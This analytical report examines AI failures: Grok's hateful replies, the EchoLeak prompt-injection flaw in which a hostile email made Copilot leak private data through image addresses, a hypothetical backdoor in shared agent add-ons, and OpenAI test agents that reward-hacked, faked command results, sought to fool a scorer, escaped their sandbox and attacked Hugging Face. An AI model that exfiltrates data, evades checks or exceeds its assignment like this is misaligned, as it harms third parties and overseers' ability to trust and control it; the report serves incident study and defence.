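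According to this explanation, the failure needed both the instructions and the users. An instruction to reflect the tone of a post is harmless when the post is about gardening but dangerous when the post is hateful, and users who noticed this could write hateful posts on purpose. The user account that provoked much of the early trouble was probably fake, according to the Daily Dot, and people then posted more examples because the first ones had attracted attention.

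### What xAI's ablation can establish

xAI ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find out which of the added lines mattered, and it identified three (quoted in Willison, 2025). The first told Grok to be blunt and unafraid to offend the politically correct, and it is the only one that would worry most readers. The second told Grok to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

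This is better evidence than OpenAI offered about its flattering update. xAI had the exact instructions, the model and the threads in which Grok had misbehaved, so it could change one thing and run the system again. After deleting the instructions, it also simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies and confirmed that the problem was gone. If xAI reported these tests accurately, at least the bad replies it tested would not have happened without the added instructions.

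xAI called three lines of Grok's instructions "operative", but it published no rates of bad replies with and without each line. It is therefore unclear whether the failure needed all three lines or any one was enough, and "operative" fits either case. Eleven lines make 2,048 possible combinations, and each combination needs many runs because a model's replies vary. xAI could have found the lines responsible with far fewer tests, but those tests could not have ruled out every other combination.

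An ablation also can't show the effect of anything that stays the same throughout it. xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". That may be true of the code update, but how a model reacts to an instruction to be blunt and engaging depends on its training. One test would be to give another company's model the same instructions and threads. If it refused to join in, Grok's training would be a contributing factor too. xAI reported no such comparison, although outsiders could attempt one with the published lines.

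### Rival explanations for Grok

Outsiders already suspected another cause when xAI made its statement. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July holiday weekend, adding a line that told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, provided they were well substantiated. xAI deleted this line after the failure but did not mention it in the later statement. The line resembles one of the three that xAI blamed, so the two might have reinforced each other, or either might have been enough to cause the failure.

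The dates are some evidence that the July 7 update was not the only cause. The Daily Dot noted that some of the strange replies people were sharing dated from July 5, so nothing that happened on July 7 can have caused them. Those earlier replies may have been a milder, unrelated problem, but the published line was new that weekend, and Musk had announced on July 4 that xAI had improved Grok significantly.

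Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, thought a change in training was a more likely cause than a change in instructions. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, he said that a developer should train a model against hate speech and not depend on a line of instructions to prevent it. Messing was discussing the one published line, before xAI revealed the eleven others, so his doubts count for less against xAI's fuller account. His argument about training still has force, because if a few lines about tone could make Grok praise Hitler, its training had given it little protection.

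Musk attributed the failure to users, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". This fits xAI's account of the threads but can't explain every case, because some of the Nazi references came without such prompting, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* dismisses xAI's explanation as a flimsy excuse and traces the trouble to Musk's efforts to give Grok his own politics. The two explanations are compatible, because Musk's efforts could explain why anyone wrote such instructions, while the code update explains why they took effect on 7 July.

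It was also unclear which model was running. Early in the episode, Grok answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein as if it were Musk. Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* reports that a tester, Wyatt Walls, took this as a hint that xAI had quietly put its new model, Grok 4, on X before announcing it. The evidence is thin, but if a new model was running, xAI's claim that the model was irrelevant would be harder to accept. *No Grok No*, a LessWrong post, suggests that the sources Grok looked up drove some of its partisan answers that month. That seems to explain slanted political analysis better than it explains praise of Hitler.

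Outsiders could check very little of this. People noticed the deleted line because xAI had begun publishing Grok's instructions after an incident in May 2025, when Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa and xAI blamed an unauthorised change. But if xAI's account is right, Grok was also receiving unpublished instructions on 8 July, and nobody outside the company could have known. The training data were also hidden. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gave xAI a score of zero on whether it tells users that it trains on data from their use of its products.

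The most likely explanation is that the old instructions triggered most of the failure, and that the model's training and the hostile threads made it possible. The evidence is not enough to determine how much the weekend's changes contributed.

A few days later, publicity about this failure led to another, this time without an attacker. Willison, citing xAI's account, reports that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web, found the viral posts about MechaHitler and gave undesirable answers based on them.

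### EchoLeak and prompt injection

Tay and Grok failed in public, but a hostile email could have exposed private data through Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim noticing. Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs.

A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's question and any documents the software has fetched as a single stretch of text, and it has no reliable way to tell which parts it should obey. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by hiding an instruction in something the model will read. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of the security company Aim Security, compared such a model to a person who does everything he reads (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*).

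In older software, a database could similarly run text typed by a user as a command. Programmers can largely prevent this by forcing the input into a strict format. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that this doesn't work for language models, because ordinary language has no strict format. A filter can only estimate which sentences are hostile, so it will sometimes be wrong.

Aim's researchers found the flaw, which they named EchoLeak, in January 2025. It depended on several ordinary features. Email programs accept messages from strangers. When an employee asks Copilot a question, Copilot searches the emails and files the employee is allowed to read and passes relevant passages to the model, so a stranger's email could reach the model alongside confidential documents. Copilot's answers could contain images, which the program displaying the answer fetched automatically. Fetching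 an image sends a request to another computer, and the address in that request can carry information. An email could therefore cause Copilot to put private data into an image's address, and displaying the answer could send that data to an outsider without the employee clicking anything.

Accepting email, searching files and displaying images all worked as intended. Microsoft had built protections against this sort of attack, including a filter for hostile instructions, another for outside links, and a list of approved sites for images, but each had a gap. The list, for example, included one of Microsoft's own services, which could fetch material from elsewhere. As with the two O-rings on Challenger, the number of protections was a poor guide to the system's safety.

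Willison gives a simpler explanation of the danger. He argues that any system will have this problem if it combines access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the leak. His explanation also makes such failures easier to foresee than Perrow would expect. A product with 30 features has 4,060 possible groups of three, too many to test thoroughly, but a reviewer can check for Willison's three conditions without testing every group. Removing one is difficult because customers want all three, and an assistant that cannot read incoming email, for example, is much less useful.

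Microsoft had a warning before EchoLeak too. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that a researcher reported in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. Like EchoLeak, it combined a hostile email with Copilot's access to the inbox, but the victim had to click a link before any data left, while EchoLeak required no click. Reddy and Gujral write that people considered such attacks largely theoretical before EchoLeak, which seems too generous to Microsoft.

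No customer is known to have suffered harm. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that Microsoft told Goldman it had fixed the flaw before it affected any customers, and that Gruss said the evidence supported this. Their statements are reassuring but not conclusive, because a successful attack would have looked to the victim like an ordinary answer, perhaps with a broken image, and outsiders have to rely on Microsoft's records.

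Fixing the flaw took about five months, which Gruss considered very long. Microsoft attempted a repair in April 2025, found more problems in May, and finished the repair on its own servers that month. Aim published its findings on 11 June. The official record rates the flaw's severity at 9.3, which counts as critical, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

### How people divided the blame

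| | Hostile party | Developer's contribution | Who deployed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Twitter users | Automatic publication and a gap in its preparations for abuse | Microsoft itself |
| Grok | X users, in some threads | Old instructions back in use, and a model that followed them | xAI itself |
| EchoLeak | Only the researchers, as far as anyone knows | Combined features and incomplete filters | Customers, mostly with default settings |

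Microsoft blamed Tay's users before it blamed itself. *Tay (chatbot)* recounts that Madhumita Murgia of The Telegraph expected the company to turn the episode into a debate about hateful Twitter users. Lee's apology was better than she expected, although his phrase "coordinated attack" still blamed the users first. When Grok failed, Musk stressed that users had manipulated it, while his company named its own code as the root cause.

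EchoLeak is the only one of the three failures in which the developer and the deploying organisations were different. Gruss told reporters that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations exposed. Most of the blame belongs to Microsoft, because it chose the defaults, wrote the filters and fixed the flaw without any action by customers, who could hardly have known about it. A company that buys an assistant is still responsible in principle for what it connects to the assistant, and a customer who kept the same settings after a public warning would deserve more of the blame.

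Researchers at Aim found the leak in Copilot by doing most of what a criminal would have had to do. They told Microsoft and waited to publish, and Microsoft thanked them. Their intentions affect how we judge them but not which features of Copilot made the leak possible.

By Chockler and Halpern's measure, a company's responsibility does not shrink because someone else acted maliciously. If a failure needs both an attacker and a faulty design, each has a degree of responsibility of 1. Courts have their own rules for cases where a third party contributed to the failure.

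An attack can itself have several parts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which someone hides a dormant rule in an add-on that many companies' AI agents share. The agents behave normally for months. Then a different person, who may never have met the first, sends an email that activates the rule, and any agent with permission to delete files and backups does so. An investigator who found only the email would miss the hidden rule, and replacing the model would leave the add-on in place.

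Matsuoka also shows how such an attack could spread between agents. Suppose there are two types of agent, and each infected agent infects fewer than one other of its own type on average. The infection would die out within each type alone, but it may keep growing if each type can also infect the other. In his worked example, the number of infected agents is multiplied by 1.092 each round, so it more than doubles in ten rounds. Isolating the agents and limiting what they can store reduces the multiplier to 0.381, and the infection soon disappears.

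He chose these numbers for illustration. Researchers have demonstrated the parts of the scenario separately, but Matsuoka found no public case up to 5 August 2026 that combined them all. By then, however, OpenAI's agents had attacked a real company with no outsider directing them.

### Why past rarity is a poor guide to attacks

Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed the 92 incidents listed in a public database of AI failures as of 2021 and found some malicious intent in only 8. Two of those 8 involved no human attacker in the usual sense. One was a video-game AI that exploited a bug, and the other was a contest between bots editing Wikipedia. They conclude that less than a tenth of AI incidents are malicious if the database is representative.

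Such a count is a reasonable description of the past, but a developer who uses it to predict attacks will go wrong. The rate of accidents depends on how often their causes coincide, and an attacker can make those causes coincide on purpose.

Suppose that one in ten million ordinary messages makes a chatbot reveal private data, and that the service handles a million messages a day. The failure will occur about once every ten days. A developer who tests 100,000 typical messages before release has only a 1 percent chance of seeing it. Now suppose an attacker works out what these messages have in common and sends a thousand of them in an afternoon. He causes as many failures as ordinary use would in 27 years. The original rate was accurate for ordinary messages, but it no longer describes the messages the service receives.

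An attacker can search for the combination deliberately. Aim's team spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned before it found EchoLeak. Williams and Yampolskiy cite an experiment by Uesato and colleagues, who disturbed an AI system's surroundings either at random or in ways chosen to make it fail. The deliberate disturbances exposed failures that random ones would almost never have revealed. Developers can use the same method before release, but a single serious weakness they miss is enough for an attacker.

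xAI's tests seem to have had this limitation. In its statement on Grok, the company said that it tests the bot's instructions against the "distribution of personas on X". If one user in a thousand is hostile, a test with a thousand typical users will include about one. When Grok began to misbehave, though, hostile users had a reason to send it many more posts, and the screenshots attracted others. Typical users were then a poor sample of the people talking to Grok.

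One response is to let the public find the failures. According to TechRadar, Lee said Microsoft had chosen Twitter partly because many people there could try Tay. Nearly ten years later, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) presented Grok's availability on X as an example of evaluating a model in the real world, with staff watching and responding quickly. Hostile users find problems that a laboratory would miss, but when Grok failed, the public saw the results before xAI had switched it off.

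Security specialists publish forecasts of attacks. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists a severity of 9.3 for another flaw that exposed information in Copilot, in October 2025, but a probability of only about 0.5 percent that anyone would exploit it in the next 30 days. Such forecasts can help a company with hundreds of flaws decide which to repair first. They are much less useful for judging whether one flaw is safe to leave alone, since a single determined attacker can exploit it despite the forecast, perhaps because its severity attracted him.

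Repeated discoveries of flaws are a better basis for predicting new ones than the number of past attacks. Researchers reported one flaw of this general kind in Copilot in February 2024 and another in January 2025. The October 2025 flaw is officially categorized as command injection, as is EchoLeak. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* records another leak in 2026. The short public descriptions of the last two do not show whether they involved the same combination of features. After 2024, Microsoft had good reason to expect more flaws like these, even if it couldn't know which features the next attacker would combine.

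## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their restricted environment, communicated with one another and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, measures hacking skill, but no one had asked the agents to attack a real company, and no one outside OpenAI set off the failure.

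On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and three outside researchers it had invited in published their own, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI's report has 37 pages and the outside report has 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Both reports discuss what the agents wanted and believed. Those words are shorthand here for patterns in what the agents wrote and did.

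About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of those involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use.

### What combined

An ExploitGym task gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent must use the flaw to obtain a secret string, called a *flag*, which proves that its attack worked. According to METR, ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of tasks are impossible because the flaw cannot be used that way. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

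That is strong evidence that impossible tasks contributed, but they were not enough on their own. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so if it spread the tasks evenly, most agents with an impossible task never used the board. Jingxuan He of the University of California, Berkeley, one of ExploitGym's creators, also told Bloomberg that earlier models had cheated on the benchmark without going beyond the sandbox and repositories provided (Doan and Anderson, *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*).

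Training had probably made the agents more willing to go further. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that it had been rewarding *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended. One agent was supposed to recreate a hidden software library but instead obtained the original and copied it, and was rewarded for it. Reward hacking became more common over the training runs that led to the research model, as did searching the surrounding systems for a way around an obstacle. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it thinks the habit spread to unofficial channels.

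We would expect these trends if the rewards caused the behaviour, but the model was presumably also getting more capable during those runs, which could have increased successful cheating by itself. A better test would compare models trained with and without the rewards. Anthropic ran an experiment closer to this, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of a Fortune article from October 2026. Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for using known loopholes, and the model then became more likely to break rules in new simulations. In a cybersecurity exercise, it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers. Although this was a different model, the experiment makes OpenAI's explanation more believable.

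OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability. After the attack, OpenAI found that restoring the usual product software and system prompt could reduce agents' tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. It restored both together, so the result does not separate their effects.

The agents' mistaken belief about how they would be scored contributed to the attack. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. OpenAI's scoring would have accepted those flags. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would review the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained a flag improperly. He told Doan and Anderson that the designers had expected shortcuts and built in a way to detect them. According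 to METR, OpenAI was not running such a check. The agents spent days looking for ways to evade the check they expected, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. If the paper had never mentioned a check, they might have submitted their flags and stopped.

The number of agents mattered because they could share what they found. Suppose an attack needs three discoveries, and each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making each one. If 1,200 agents work separately, the chance that any one of them makes all three is about one in a million. If they share everything, there is a 70 percent chance that at least one agent makes a given discovery, and about a one-in-three chance that the group makes all three. These numbers are invented, but METR concluded that the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much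 more time. Testing one agent would have given little warning of this, just as testing one Waymo car would not have revealed the backlog in San Francisco.

### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI attributes the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistence, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. But by its own account, all three had already occurred together in May. On 8 May, an agent in training was given a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach, and kept trying for a long time. On 12 May, another agent with a similar problem left a note asking other agents for the missing file. The next day, more agents found such notes and began adding their own.

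OpenAI's staff saw parts of this at least three times before the attack:

| Date | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | No wider response until July |
| 27 June | An ExploitGym run using a message board, found after a security alert | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal service they shared | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |

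Agents had a new board working by the end of 8 July. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents had not understood that the earlier board existed or why it mattered. As at Dhahran, the necessary knowledge existed but was divided among different people. The July repairs were a sensible response to a security flaw, but they did not address the agents' habit of looking for flaws.

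The delay may also have changed the model. OpenAI says that some of the research model's training took place while agents had the board and internet access, and that this training reinforced the use of improvised channels. If so, acting in May would have removed some of the cause as well as giving the company more time.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's investigators found evidence that its own agents were responsible only after a separate alert on 19 July. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. But cheating by agents was common enough that a single report may not have seemed urgent. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* mentions an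 earlier METR study that documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Those incidents also make it harder to call the behaviours that led to the attack rare.

### Test answers or the scorer?

OpenAI's first explanation, in July, was that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*. OpenAI's August report kept this explanation, but METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

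METR's most direct evidence comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. An AI system read their records and listed the reasons each agent had written down. It found that 97 agents had expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, so at least 86 had expressed both. METR's conclusion depends more on a second step, in which the system chose one main motive for each agent. It chose the scorer for around 60 and solutions or earlier attempts for roughly 30.

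The researchers did not have time to check these classifications carefully. If the system had wrongly assigned a quarter of the 60, the two motives would be tied. The researchers also note that the categories overlap, because an agent might read earlier attempts to find a solution or to learn how the scorer had judged them. And agents that joined at the busiest hour may have had different reasons from those that began looking for a way into Hugging Face two days earlier.

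The agents' behaviour gives METR's view more support. Many had concluded that their tasks were impossible, so searching for a proper solution made little sense. Some gave up any chance of completing their tasks by ending their runs early to collect information about the scorer for the others, which is hard to explain as a search for answers. But these experiments took place elsewhere on the board, and an agent could care about the scorer there and still attack Hugging Face for other reasons. OpenAI reports that agents took private files from CyberGym, an older, overlapping benchmark, and either motive could explain this.

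In both accounts, the agents were after a passing score, but the difference between the accounts matters for prevention. If the agents wanted answers, keeping answers off the internet would help. If they wanted to get past a check they had read about, removing the impossible tasks or telling the agents plainly how OpenAI would score them might have helped more.

Neither account fully explains why the agents cheated instead of giving up. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors looked at how the July test graded failure. An agent that could not solve its task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or OpenAI caught it cheating, according to Financiarul. Suppose a pass is worth 1 and an honest failure 0, and cheating succeeds with probability p but costs a penalty c if it fails. The expected score from cheating is then:

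$$p - (1-p)\,c$$

Without a penalty, cheating beats honesty if it has any chance of succeeding, whereas with a penalty of 1 it has to succeed more than half the time. Knox thinks the lack of a penalty was probably one reason for what happened. That is plausible, but a test does not normally train the model taking it, so the missing penalty could have influenced the agents only through habits from earlier training or what they understood about the scoring.

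### Reading an agent's reasons

METR had the agents' written reasoning from about 1,300 runs, and there are good reasons to take it seriously. METR says that OpenAI tries to avoid training on this reasoning, so training gave the models less reason to learn to disguise it. The agents also seem to have assumed that the scorer would not read it. They wrote openly about cheating and faking evidence, and they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. One wrote "task impossible, peers doing it" and carried on.

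But written reasoning can leave out things that influenced the agent. Many agents had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them and wrote only that they hoped to find something useful. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours quickly joined the attack. This suggests that seeing others take part influenced them, yet the AI system recorded helping other agents as a reason for only 21 of the 100 agents it examined, and an assignment from another agent for 25. An agent might join mostly because the others had and then write down a more specific reason.

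Investigators can normally check an agent's reasoning against its actions, but some of these agents had tampered with the record of what they did. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, in which the record showed a false result for a command. All the cases it found were small tests and easy to spot, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones.

METR also found that agents often wrote about evading automated checks but rarely about deceiving people. Only three to six considered telling a human what was happening, and none did. METR's searches could easily have missed a few serious cases, so they are better evidence of what was common than of the worst thing any agent attempted.

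The best way to determine the agents' motive would be an experiment. For example, researchers could give new agents the scorer's code and see whether they still tried to break into other systems. If the original agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, most of the new ones should not try. But METR had no access to the research model, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either, because the company had shut it down and restricted access to it after the attack. This was a reasonable safety measure, but it prevented the kind of rerun that had helped Anthropic's engineers find the faults in their case.

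### Three people and six days

The outside researchers originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back for two more visits in August, for a total of six days. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way is likely to make the intrusion look more central than it was. On the third visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from agents that had used the main board.

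The added data changed the researchers' conclusions. Greenblatt wrote that their understanding of what the agents were trying to do "shifted greatly" during the last visit (quoted in Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). If the investigation had ended after two days, as planned, the researchers might well have reported a different motive.

Even six days was far too short to read everything. The board held more than 70,000 messages and files, and the transcripts were often many millions of tokens long. One person reading full-time would need about 30 years to read 1,300 transcripts of only one million tokens each.

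The researchers therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and these often directed further agents of their own. This work used roughly $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. The agents searched the transcripts, classified what they found and picked out passages for the researchers to read. They also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow.

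These tools made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. When one agent submitted malicious code under an innocent description, the tool's summary did not make the deception clear. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so METR could not rule out that it was misleading the investigators, although they saw no specific sign of this.

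Some of the findings are more reliable than this suggests. To check whether their data were complete, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Findings about when messages were sent and how many there were also depend much less on an AI tool's judgement than findings about motives do.

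At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR thinks something outside the agents probably ended their runs but does not know what, so it is unclear how much further the attack would have gone.

METR says it is less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. It also says that without AI, the work would have been impossible in the time available, and it stands by its main conclusions on the questions it was allowed to study.

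### What the outside team could not examine

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July onwards. The agreement excluded the incidents in May, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's safeguards and its response. It also excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. As a result, outsiders checked only some of the contributing factors that OpenAI named:

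| Contributing factor | OpenAI's evidence | Could the outside team check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Most tasks on the board were unsolved ones | Largely, from messages and transcripts |
| Sharing between agents | Records of the board | Yes |
| Rewards in training | Review of past training runs | No |
| Missing product safeguards | Later test with them restored | No |
| Missed warnings | Its own internal records | Mostly not |

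In July, METR had proposed much more than these limits allow. According to The Decoder, it wanted independent researchers to lead or closely review such investigations, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public. It allowed the researchers to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, so they paraphrased others. It also removed some numbers and details about the research model to protect its intellectual property. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, nothing OpenAI removed was important to its conclusions. The researchers took no payment, but they admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their choices while drafting.

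Jackson and Ford argue that a company with strong incentives should not decide who investigates it and what they see. They credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders at all and accept that the limits could have legitimate reasons. In his Don't Worry About the Vase blog post *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz was far more impressed by the outside report than by OpenAI's, which he thought showed little reflection on the company's decisions and safety culture. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

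A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* asked for the kind of access the NTSB gets, and for editorial independence. After the crash in Tempe, the NTSB could examine how Uber supervised its operators and blame the company's safety culture, but METR's agreement ruled out the equivalent questions about OpenAI. Cotra has also said that outsiders should not have to rely on companies to share data voluntarily, which is partly a question of whether the law should require companies to report incidents.

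OpenAI does not control all of the evidence. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from its own logs and other sources. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a post by a security company, describes 510 files the company collected from places where agents had stored their work. The uploads stop at 01:38 on 12 July, which fits METR's finding that many agents stopped at around 01:30. These records can confirm parts of the timeline, but they cover less than nine hours and are poor evidence of motive. Like most people before METR published the agents' reasoning, the company inferred that the agents wanted the test's solution.

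METR and Redwood got deeper access, including to internal code and documents, in a separate pilot at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August that examined how the company monitors its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitoring system. The public learned less this time, because the version published on 22 October was a broad summary of the 61-page report OpenAI received, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI said it had repaired the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

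## Experiments on finding the step where an AI agent system failed

METR's investigators used AI agents to read OpenAI's transcripts, but they couldn't measure how often those agents were right because they had no answer key. Since 2025, several research groups have built answer keys for much smaller failures. They collect *traces*, the recorded sequences of an agent's inputs, outputs and actions, from failed runs. Experts mark where each run went wrong, and the researchers test whether a language model picks the same place. They call this task *failure attribution*.

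Most of the runs in these experiments come from teams of agents that take turns, each with a role such as planning, browsing the web or writing code. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, warn that when such agents depend closely on one another, a single invented fact or misdirected message can spread through the team and obscure where the problem started. Experts can therefore find it hard to agree on which step to record as the correct answer.

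### Which mistake counts?

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, ask for the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failed run into a successful one:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau) = 1 \ \text{ and } \ Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}$$

Here τ is the original run, τ^(t) is the same run with the mistake at step t corrected, and Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.

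Suppose a team of agents is planning a day out. At step 3, a browsing agent misreads a museum's closing time as 6 p.m. instead of 5 p.m. At step 4, a planning agent schedules a visit for 5:15 p.m. At step 5, a checking agent that is supposed to compare the plan with the museum's website approves the plan. Correcting either step 3 or step 5 would have prevented the failure.

The earliest-error rule attributes the failure to the browsing agent at step 3. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, would attribute it to the checker at step 5, because they look for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. They treat a mistake as recoverable as long as a later agent still has the job of catching it.

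Neither rule fits the facts better. Like the fire in the wet forest, the failure would not have happened without both mistakes, so each is a but-for cause. If the browsing agent makes such a mistake in 10 percent of runs and the checker misses half of them, 5 percent of runs fail. Halving either agent's error rate reduces that to 2.5 percent. An engineer might still prefer to improve the checker because it could then catch other agents' mistakes too. That benefit to future runs doesn't determine which agent caused this failure.

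Both rules are also harder to apply than they look. Zhang and colleagues let the analyst change the steps after the corrected one "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would make a harmless spelling mistake at step 1 decisive, because an analyst who corrects it could then repair steps 3 and 5 too. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by defining the corrected run as one in which the system itself continues from the corrected step. But agents behave differently from run to run, and the definition doesn't settle whether a mistake was decisive if the system succeeds in, for example, six of ten attempts after the correction.

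The rule about inevitable failure has the opposite problem. Failure is rarely strictly inevitable until the user has the plan, because a later agent might reread the museum's website. In practice, the annotators have to judge which agents were responsible for each check.

### What 53.5 and 14.2 percent mean

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. A program called CaptainAgent built 126 of these systems, assembling a team of agents for each question. People designed the other system, Magentic-One, by hand. It has five agents and supplied 58 of the runs. The questions came from GAIA and AssistantBench, two existing tests of AI assistants, and involved work such as searching the web and reading files.

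Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labeling the runs, or 27 minutes per run. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own labels and settled those by discussion.

The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the responsible agent and the decisive step in three ways. It could read the whole log at once and answer. It could read one step at a time and stop at the first step it judged to be a mistake. Or it could do a binary search, deciding which half of the log contained the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. These are the average scores across both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the question:

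| Method | Responsible agent | Decisive step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The paper's abstract reports that "the best method" identifies the responsible agent with 53.5 percent accuracy and the failed step with 14.2 percent, but the two figures belong to different methods. Reading the whole log at once helps the model compare the agents, but it finds the exact step less often than random guessing would. Reading step by step is better for locating the mistake, but the model has to judge each action before seeing its results.

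The averages also combine very different results for short and long logs. CaptainAgent's logs have at most ten steps, which is why random guessing does so well on them. With the correct answer available, the step-by-step method found 25.5 percent of the decisive steps in those logs but only 7.0 percent in Magentic-One's. In the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

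Requiring a method to name the exact step is a strict standard. On the Magentic-One logs, the all-at-once method came within five steps of the labeled step 43.1 percent of the time. That range covers about a fifth of the average log, so the method did better than chance and could save an engineer some reading. Zhang and colleagues also combined two methods, first naming an agent from the whole log and then checking only that agent's steps. This raised exact-step accuracy on those logs from 7.9 to 12.3 percent but used more computation. Replacing GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek-R1, two models that reason at length before answering, did not consistently improve the results.

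### What missing records cost

Chen and colleagues think the logs are part of the problem, because Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it received. Suppose the browsing agent reports the museum's closing time correctly, but the software that passes messages between agents drops that line. The planner would seem to have ignored the closing time in a log of outputs alone. A log that included inputs would show that the planner never received it.

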